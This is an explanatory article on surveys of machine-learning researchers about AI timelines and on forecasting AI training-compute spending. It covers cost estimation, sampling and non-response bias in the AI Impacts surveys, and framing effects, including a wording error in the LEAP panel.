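# Expert surveys of machine-learning researchers and forecasts of AI training compute spending

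## Training costs, researcher surveys and expert panels: the basic ideas

In surveys that the research group AI Impacts has run in several rounds since 2016, machine-learning researchers estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach various milestones and what drives progress towards them. Smaller panels forecast how much money companies will spend on the computation used to train AI systems. The two subjects are related because training has become expensive. The amount of computation used to train new AI models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps databases on AI development, attributes most of that growth to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware.

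### Training runs and compute

A current AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, engineers run software that repeatedly feeds it examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. One continuous process of this kind is called a training run, and it occupies thousands of specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), for weeks or months. Running the trained model for users is called inference, and it requires additional computation.

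Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. If a developer keeps the count secret, outsiders can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run, each chip's peak speed and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain in practice.

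Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020 and 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that Google used 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra later that year. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of known models is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies have disclosed little about their newest models, so larger runs may well exist.

### From compute to dollars

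Price-performance, the amount of compute that one dollar buys, turns operations into money:

*cost of a training run = compute ÷ price-performance*

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, show how to calculate the cost of a training run on rented chips. They multiply a chip's peak speed by its utilisation and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour to get the compute from one chip-hour. They then divide the run's compute by that figure to get the number of chip-hours, and multiply by the hourly rent per chip to get the cost.

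Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 11.2 million chip-hours, or 47 days on 10,000 chips. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the run would cost about $22 million.

The 25% and the $2 are guesses within the ranges that Denain and Wu use, which are 15% to 35% for utilisation in the main stage of training and $1.50 to $3 for the rent. The same run would cost $12 million with the most favourable pair of values and $56 million with the least favourable. Most published training costs are estimates of this kind, and two of them can differ by a factor of two even when everyone agrees about the model.

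### What "cost" can mean

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compares the rental cost of a training run with two other measures. The amortised cost is the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value as better ones come out, keeping about 72% of their purchase price after a year, so a three-month run uses up roughly 8% of the hardware's value at the start. The acquisition cost is the full price of buying the cluster. For GPT-4, they estimate an amortised cost of $40 million and an acquisition cost of $800 million. Rental estimates are about twice as high as amortised ones on average, and Cottier and colleagues expect them to be too high for the largest models, whose developers usually own their chips or have private rental deals.

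The amortised cost is better for studying the economics of training and selling models over several years, while the acquisition cost better reflects what a newcomer without a cluster would have to spend up front. Anyone who asks a panel for the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030 has to specify which cost they mean, or the answers may differ twenty-fold simply because panellists used different measures.

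All of these measures, as applied so far, cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. They leave out the small experiments, failed attempts and creation of training data that come before it. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, based mostly on evidence from GPT-3 and two other early language models. Research staff are a further expense, making up 29% to 49% of the total development cost of the four models the study examined.

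Company accounts suggest a wider gap. Denain and Wu find that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The two results do not strictly conflict, because a company's R&D budget also pays for basic research and for models that are never released. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they take up a larger share of spending than of FLOP.

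A laboratory's total compute bill also includes inference. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, with final training runs accounting for roughly $500 million of the total. OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Such bills can rise without any training run becoming more expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that inference took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, a larger share than the year before.

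Private investment in AI is the money that investors pay for stakes in AI companies. Statisticians count it when a company raises it, which may be years before the company spends it. Much of it goes to salaries. It excludes most of what Google and Meta spend on their own laboratories, because the parent companies fund those.

Capital spending on data centres is the largest of these quantities. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the 2026 total for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at more than $720 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own guidance and gets $720–740 billion. Its figures imply about $250 billion for 2024, some five hundred times what OpenAI spent on final training runs that year. According to *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026), part of the money goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity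 and to the upkeep of existing systems. Much of the hardware serves cloud customers or runs the systems that choose what users see on social media. Adding these quantities together would also count some dollars more than once. For example, OpenAI raises money from investors and pays part of it to Microsoft as rent for data centres that Microsoft has already recorded as capital spending.

### How growth rates combine

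Since cost equals compute divided by price-performance, compute equals spending times price-performance, and the yearly growth factors multiply in the same way:

*growth of compute ≈ growth of spending × growth of price-performance*

The current values in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) fit this well. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, which multiply to 5.2-fold. The measured growth in training compute for leading language models is 5-fold a year. Some of the agreement is luck. The compute series begins in 2020 and the performance-per-dollar series in 2023, and Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar from purchase prices and the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real training runs do not reach. Performance per dollar also grows unevenly. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers turned to Nvidia's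 Blackwell chips.

Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. In years, it equals the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A quantity that grows five-fold a year doubles every 5.2 months, and one that grows 1.49-fold a year doubles every 1.7 years. If training budgets stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would slow from the faster of these rates to the slower one, so a forecast of compute depends heavily on a forecast of spending.

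The compute used in a training run also depends on training time and utilisation. Higher utilisation yields more compute per dollar on any measure of cost. The effect of a longer run on cost depends on whether the developer rents or owns its hardware. A developer that rents pays for every extra week, so its spending already reflects the extra time. A developer that owns its cluster pays little more than the electricity for the extra weeks, so its compute can grow while the acquisition cost stays the same.

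Looking at hardware rather than dollars, Epoch AI finds that each year the chips in large training runs became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Utilisation rose by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year in the few models with data. Epoch AI judges runs of more than about nine months to be uneconomic and expects leading models to reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers will need more chips or better ones to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

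### How forecasters write down uncertainty

A forecaster who is unsure of a number can give percentiles. The forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the true number is at or below the 10th percentile, and a 90% chance that it is at or below the 90th. The 50th percentile is the median, which the forecaster thinks the true number is equally likely to fall above or below.

For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimated 10th and 90th percentiles of 40,000 and 100,000 chips, 90 and 165 days, and $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives $1.2 billion. The cost's 10th and 90th percentiles are closer together than this, because all three inputs are unlikely to be low, or high, at once. If the inputs are independent and each follows a log-normal curve (a bell curve on a scale where equal steps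 are equal multiples), the cost has a 10th percentile of about $205 million, a median of $390 million and a 90th percentile of $750 million. Analysts usually get such figures by simulation; Denain and Wu draw 50,000 random combinations of their inputs.

Each percentile is one point on a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the probability that the true value is at or below each amount. In the GPT-4.5 example, the curve reaches 0.1 at $205 million and 0.9 at $750 million, which leaves a 10% chance of a cost above $750 million.

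The same kind of curve works for dates, but it may level off below 1 if the forecaster thinks the event might never happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. It cites 2047 as the 2023 survey's median estimate for high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A median of 2047 leaves a 50% chance that such machines come later or not at all.

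Percentiles can also describe how forecasts vary across a group. If a panel's report gives the 90th percentile of its members' medians, that figure reflects how much the members disagree. Members can give similar medians even when each of them is very unsure.

### Four ways to forecast

Forecasters divide their methods into judgemental ones, which collect people's opinions, and statistical ones, which work from data (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress*). Three judgemental methods and one statistical method matter for forecasting training costs.

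In a one-off survey, the organisers write to many researchers in a field, and each answers once, alone. A large sample shows how widely opinion in the field varies. But Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of a question can change the answers a lot, that people optimistic about a field may be more likely to work in it, and that AI experts have no track record of predicting when AI will arrive. If a survey is repeated, the results can shift between rounds because new people responded or because earlier respondents changed their minds.

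A standing panel avoids some of that by surveying the same people repeatedly. The main example in AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025.

Tournaments add discussion and scoring. Participants forecast precisely worded questions, read one another's arguments and revise their forecasts, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The same institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT) brought together subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Sarma and colleagues report that months of debate did not settle their differences over AI risk. Scoring is also much less useful for distant questions, because a forecast for 2050 cannot be scored until then.

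Trend extrapolation forecasts by assuming that a past rate of change will continue. Its best-known success in AI is a chess forecast. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in their 1995 textbook, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

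Cottier and colleagues extrapolate training costs in the same way. They start from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and assume costs grow 2.4-fold a year, which puts the most expensive publicly announced model at about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Their 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 2.0 to 2.9, and those two rates would give roughly $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion.

Choosing a growth rate requires judgement. In 2024, Epoch AI checked whether the trend could have predicted GPT-4's training compute from GPT-3's. Growth of 4-fold a year gives 10²⁵ FLOP, within a factor of two of GPT-4's estimated compute, but that rate came partly from data on the models being tested. With only data from before GPT-3, the analysts would have had to consider rates from 3-fold to 7-fold a year. The highest resulting prediction for GPT-4 would have been about ten times the lowest.

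### From beliefs about progress to dollar forecasts

Several steps connect a researcher's opinion about AI to a dollar forecast for a future training run. Researchers hold views on how much of past progress came from compute. If more compute keeps producing better models, companies have a reason to keep paying for it. How long they can do so depends on how much revenue the models bring in, how many chips and how much electricity suppliers can deliver, and the spending ceiling, which is the most that a company or country could or would pay for one training run. Panel members weigh these arguments and forecast training-run spending as percentiles in dollars. Modellers can then multiply forecast spending by forecast price-performance to get the compute available in each future year, and compare it with a guess at how much advanced AI would need.

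The evidence for these steps is uneven. In their written reasons, panel members draw on published claims about how long costs can grow. The link to machine-learning researchers is weaker, because the best-known surveys cover capabilities rather than dollars, and the best-documented panel on training spending included few AI specialists. Treating a spending forecast as the view of the machine-learning profession is therefore mostly an assumption.

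## Which researchers are asked and which of them answer

Machine-learning research has no professional register, so survey organisers have to decide who counts as a researcher. Different organisers have chosen conference delegates, the most-cited authors, or everyone who published at certain venues. This choice affects the forecasts, and so does non-response, because most of the people they contact never reply.

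### Choosing whom to invite

Early organisers often surveyed people attending a relevant conference. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) lists two examples. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel collected 21 answers on paper at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 answers at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence.

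Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 answers. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 64% of the delegates from an AGI conference replied, compared with 31% of everyone contacted, and that only 29 of the 170 answers came from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. According to Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, the AGI groups gave the earliest dates of the four, so the group with the highest response rate pulled the combined result towards earlier dates.

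The main series since then, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), uses author lists instead. AI Impacts writes to people who published at leading machine-learning venues in the previous year. Most machine-learning research is published at peer-reviewed conferences, and NeurIPS and ICML are the two that every round before 2024 drew on. Anyone can check such a list, and the organisers do not have to judge who is an expert.

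Using an author list also skews the sample. It gives a first-year doctoral student the same weight as the head of a laboratory. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years. The list also omits people who published nothing at those venues that year, probably including many company engineers whose work on large models is confidential.

Extending the list to other parts of AI seems to matter less. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) compared the machine-learning researchers it surveyed with the AI and robotics experts in Walsh's survey. The median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2057 among the machine-learning researchers, 2061 among Walsh's AI experts and 2065 among the roboticists. Walsh's definition was easier to meet, since it required machines to do only most professions as well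 as a typical person, so the groups disagreed somewhat more than the dates suggest.

Where people studied made a much larger difference. In the same 2016 survey, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those with degrees from North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. Two surveys that follow the same rules could get different dates if more people with Asian degrees answered one of them.

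### The main surveys since 2016

| Survey | Authors invited | Contacted | Answered | Response rate | Answers on the date of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 259 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2018 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | 289 |
| ESPAI 2022 | Half of NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 461 |
| ESPAI 2023 | Six venues, 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 1,714 |

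Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the 2016 survey in May and June. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier one, ran a follow-up in late 2019 and reported it in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022). Their questionnaire also covered ethics, governance and immigration, and 214 of the 524 respondents skipped the forecasting questions. After removing a few illogical or unreadable answers, they had 296 sets of forecasts, from 11% of the people they had contacted.

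Zhang and colleagues also wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 could be matched to their earlier forecasts. Because these 49 people answered both times, new respondents cannot explain a change in their forecasts. Their forecast year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2062 to 2076. The shift was not statistically significant, and with so few people it could easily be chance.

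The 2019 survey used a reworded question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for people contacted for the first time, asking about machines that outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. AI Impacts therefore does not treat much of the 2019 data as directly comparable with its own surveys.

For ESPAI 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the authors because another survey team was using the other half. The full list had about 8,500 authors, roughly five times as many as in 2016. Even if everyone on the 2016 list had still been publishing at the two conferences, they would have made up less than a fifth of the 2022 list. The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between the two surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but the forecasts came from largely different people.

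*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 round added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). Between the two rounds, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. To check whether the added venues explained the new results, Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had not. The two groups' HLMI dates differed by about three months, so the 13-year change did not come from adding venues.

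The results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey, still unpublished in October 2025, have since appeared as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Katja Grace, who leads the series, has mentioned writing to "tens of thousands" of people in 2024. If that means at least 20,000, the response rate was 8% or lower, about half the 2023 rate.

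### How non-response distorts a result

For the 2023 round, the team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459. About 3,270 people, fewer than a fifth of those with working addresses, opened the survey. Of these, 2,778 answered at least one question and 2,650 finished.

These losses do no harm if the people who drop out think much like those who stay. Non-response bias arises when they think differently. For any average, its size is:

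*error = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)*

In 2023, respondents gave HLMI an average probability of 50% by 2047. If non-respondents would have given 40%, then with a 15% response rate the average for everyone contacted would be 41.5%, and the survey's figure would be 8.5 percentage points too high. The error would be 7.9 points with a 21% response rate and 9.6 points with a 4% response rate.

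The gap in opinion between people who answer and people who don't therefore matters more than the response rate, at least when rates are this low. Raising the rate helps mainly if it brings in people with different views. A larger sample does not help, because the usual margin of error covers only random variation among people willing to answer. If half of the respondents agree with a statement, that margin is about 5 points for 352 people and 2 points for 2,778.

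### Remedies

Survey organisers cannot measure the opinions of people who don't respond, so they try to keep opinions from affecting who responds. AI Impacts' 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, the subject of the survey's most widely quoted results. Recipients could still have guessed that the survey covered risk, because the emails included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds. Anyone who found AI's future a tiresome subject could also have ignored the email for that reason.

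Payment gives people a reason to answer that is unrelated to their views. In 2023 the team took two random groups of 1,003 authors and offered one group $50 each and the other nothing. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took a median of 16 minutes. Repeated reminders also helped in 2022, raising the response rate from 8–9% after the first invitation to about 17%.

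People are less likely to give up on a short questionnaire, so AI Impacts gives each respondent a random selection of questions. Those who receive a given question then differ from the other respondents only by chance, but each question gets fewer answers. In 2023, each of the 39 questions about specific tasks got around 250 answers. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, although some critics took the low counts as a sign that people had refused to answer.

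Researchers can use public information to compare people who answered a survey with those who did not. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found that respondents had an average of 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, against 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for non-respondents. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference in 2019, when 33% of respondents but only 20% of non-respondents were doctoral students. Senior researchers evidently answer less often. In the 2016 survey, however, neither citations nor seniority predicted when someone expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so having more senior respondents would probably have changed the forecast little.

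### What the 2023 checks imply

For the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents:

- People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common.
- Authors with at least 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the overall rate.
- People who had done their undergraduate study in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate.

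Women made up about a tenth of the authors, so their absence could have only a limited effect on the results. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes from HLMI, good or bad, so the survey probably slightly overstates how likely researchers think extreme outcomes are.

Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. They made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and gave their region. Dividing by 0.84 puts their share of the full population at about 46%, and giving them the extra 7% of the weight brings the average forecast forward by roughly ten months. Their underrepresentation therefore probably makes the survey's HLMI date a little too late, but the correction is small compared with the 13-year drop since 2022.

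This calculation assumes that Asian graduates who ignored the survey think like those who answered it. Such checks can correct for region or gender, but they cannot detect whether people who answered hold different opinions from people with the same background who did not.

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Grace replied to criticism of this kind in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, noting that only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought still put the median probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%, the same as the whole group.

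That is good evidence that the 5% median did not come from people who were already very worried about AI. It is weaker evidence about the forecast dates, because excitement could draw people to a survey on "AI progress" as easily as worry could, and Grace does not report the same test for the HLMI forecast.

### A larger survey with a lower response rate

O'Donovan and co-authors surveyed AI researchers in 2025, mainly about their attitudes. They received about 4,250 answers, 53% more than ESPAI 2023. Their response rate was 4%, which implies roughly 100,000 invitations. Grace argues that their method was worse than ESPAI's in most relevant ways. She says they chose whom to invite by criteria that outsiders cannot inspect, excluded about 20% of completed questionnaires, and did not appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias.

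Grace runs the competing survey, so her assessment is hardly neutral. The low response rate matters less than it seems. By the formula above, a given gap in opinion between respondents and non-respondents produces an error only 13% larger at a 4% response rate than at 15%. Low rates are also normal for very large mailings. Grace cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton that found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but she expected only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, based on that analysis. Her stronger point is that without a comparison of the two groups, readers cannot tell the size or direction of the gap.

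### Are these the right experts?

Even a perfect sample of authors would contain people who know how to build AI systems, which is different from knowing how to forecast them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and add that researchers may know little about the non-technical factors that shape AI's path. Corporate budgets are one such factor, and a researcher can write a good paper on training methods without knowing how much Microsoft can borrow or what its directors would approve.

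In the FAQ, Grace gives two reasons for asking researchers anyway. First, whether or not researchers' fears are justified, the survey disproved the common claim that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk. Second, she argues that policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, and that without a trustworthy quantitative model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and does not claim that they are highly reliable.

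Both reasons are persuasive for the questions that ESPAI asks, but less so for spending. Researchers' opinions about risk are news in themselves, while few people would want a poll of authors on next year's capital budgets for its own sake. Spending forecasts can also start from something better than a guess, including company guidance on capital spending and the measured growth of training costs. By Grace's own standard, good quantitative evidence should take priority where it exists. Researchers can still contribute judgements that accountants cannot, such as whether a run ten times larger would produce a much better model.

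In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 68 people estimated how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade if AI research had received half as much funding. This is the ESPAI question most closely related to spending.

A survey about future training costs would need respondents who mostly don't appear on author lists. Finance staff at the large technology companies know how much cash is available and what return the company expects on it. Chip and data-centre specialists know how many processors manufacturers can deliver and how long a new site waits for electricity. Laboratory leaders decide how to divide their compute among one large training run, experiments and serving customers. Some of them co-author papers, but the 2023 comparison suggests that authors in industry are the least likely of the groups examined to reply. Their lower response rate seems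 to have had little effect on HLMI dates, but it could matter a great deal for spending forecasts, because they are the respondents most likely to have seen a real training budget.

Such people are harder to recruit than published researchers. They are not on any public list, so organisers would have to pick them by hand and could not calculate a meaningful response rate. Many would also have confidentiality obligations or a commercial interest in making their company's plans look large.

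## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

Even well-chosen respondents can give very different forecasts of the same event when the organisers reword the question. This is called a framing effect. Organisers can measure it by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings and comparing their answers. AI Impacts did this in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

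AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* has two versions of each question about timing. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimate how many years it will take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. In the fixed-years framing, they estimate the chance that HLMI will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent gets only one of the two framings.

The two groups' results differ, which would not happen if most respondents had a firm cumulative distribution in mind and read three points off it in either version. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers to a 2023 question about when machines could do the whole job of a retail salesperson better and more cheaply than a person. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities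 group expected the chance to reach 50% by then. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 90% chance by 2073, while at least 85% of the other group thought the chance would reach 90% before then.

Grace and colleagues found the same pattern for HLMI. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, 17 years away, while the fixed-years group gave it the same chance by 2057, 34 years away. More than 800 people answered each version of the question. The survey's published date of 2047 comes from combining both groups' answers into one curve.

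The wording therefore changed the forecast by 17 years, while the combined forecast changed by only 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Wording doesn't explain that 13-year change, because AI Impacts split respondents evenly between the framings in both rounds. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was slightly nearer than the combined 2022 forecast, which was 37 years away.

Nobody has shown why the fixed-years framing produces later dates. Respondents may take the numbers in the question as a hint. A list that starts at 10 years and ends at 40 could suggest that HLMI is decades away, while people who choose their own years can write 3 or 5.

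Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, because high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has not arrived and there is no date to compare the forecasts with. Simpler milestones that machines have already reached offer only a weak test. The fixed-probabilities framing consistently gives earlier dates, so it will score better if AI advances faster than researchers expected and worse if it advances more slowly. One surprise, such as a sudden improvement in language models, can bring dozens of milestones forward together. A fair comparison would need many milestones that depend on different advances, including some that machines failed to reach on time.

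### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts also describes the end point of automation as either the automation of every task (HLMI) or the automation of every occupation (full automation of labor, or FAOL). FAOL is reached when unaided machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore jobs or tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible rather than what employers would adopt.

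In 2023, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. The raw answers that Adamczewski published show the gap in both framings:

| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI (tasks) | FAOL (occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
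| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The last row has two different periods because of a mistake in an early survey, which AI Impacts kept so that later rounds would be comparable.

The 69-year gap is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, or will soon be able to. FAOL should therefore arrive at about the same time as HLMI, yet its forecast date has been more than 60 years later in all three surveys.

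Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the forecasts differ, but they point to two differences between the questions besides the definitions. One is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who fear a war or a collapse might therefore give FAOL a lower probability. That fear is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the fixed-years framing, the average chance within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If HLMI and FAOL were the same event and disruption explained the entire gap, respondents would have to expect, on average, a 65% chance that disruption halts progress within 20 years.

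The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated and estimate when that will happen, so they have just been thinking about the hardest case when they reach FAOL. In 2023, the largest group of these jobs, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical occupations, the respondents' own field. People who answer the HLMI question get no such prompt and may have more ordinary tasks in mind.

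Respondents may also think that a job is more than the sum of its tasks. In that case the two questions concern different events, and some of the gap reflects a real difference in what respondents expect. AI Impacts could separate these explanations by giving a random half of the FAOL group the assumption about disruption, or by asking another random group about FAOL without first asking about the four occupations.

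If the order of the questions explains the gap between the two dates, FAOL's later date could be the more considered one, because respondents had thought about the obstacles before giving it. It could also be too late, if they gave too much weight to one stubborn example. The same survey also asked respondents how far their own research area had come towards human-level ability since they joined it. Continuing each area's past pace gave a median of 19 more years, closer to the 24 for HLMI than the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, though, because the research areas together don't cover all human tasks.

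Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates, and the other 13 gave neither. Readers of the six would not learn that the survey's similar question about FAOL produced a forecast 69 years later. Adamczewski suggests that experts' opinion on the timing may be "undefined or unstable", meaning that many respondents have no fixed forecast and instead make one up from whatever the question brings to mind.

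### A share of the panel and a probability

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's organisers asked one question in 2025 but reported the answers as if they had asked another. Panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Members then forecast what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

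When Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) first presented the results of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* in November 2025, they reported the average expert's answers, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, as the probabilities of those scenarios. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. If an election model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 70%, 80% or 90%, but it is certainly not 55%.

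The blogger titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, showed how far apart the figures can be, using the example of a panellist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% likely to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is also 36% if 90% of members would choose it when progress is rapid and 20% would when it isn't.

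The forecaster's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is 36%. Under absolute error, it would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

The same calculation also works backwards from the published figure. If a panellist with these views about her colleagues forecasts a 23% share for "rapid", she must think rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. A panellist who misreads the question and thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance would give the same answer. Readers can't tell from the published average how many panellists misread the question, but the panel probably included both kinds. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, and David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, later said he had misread the question.

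By 2 December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted the new wording for both scenarios that month. The report now accurately describes what the organisers asked, but there is no way to tell from the correction what each panellist meant.

The institute chose its unusual question so that it could score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the organisers will be able to count the panel's votes. The institute's researchers also told titotal that the error had little effect on their five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but recommended asking directly for the probability of each scenario, alongside a question that can be scored. That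 seems right, since a direct question takes the panel a minute and gives readers the figure they want.

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used a clearer question. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The result is easy to report because the event either happens or doesn't, but each answer still depends on both the panellist's view of AI and her view of her colleagues' judgement.

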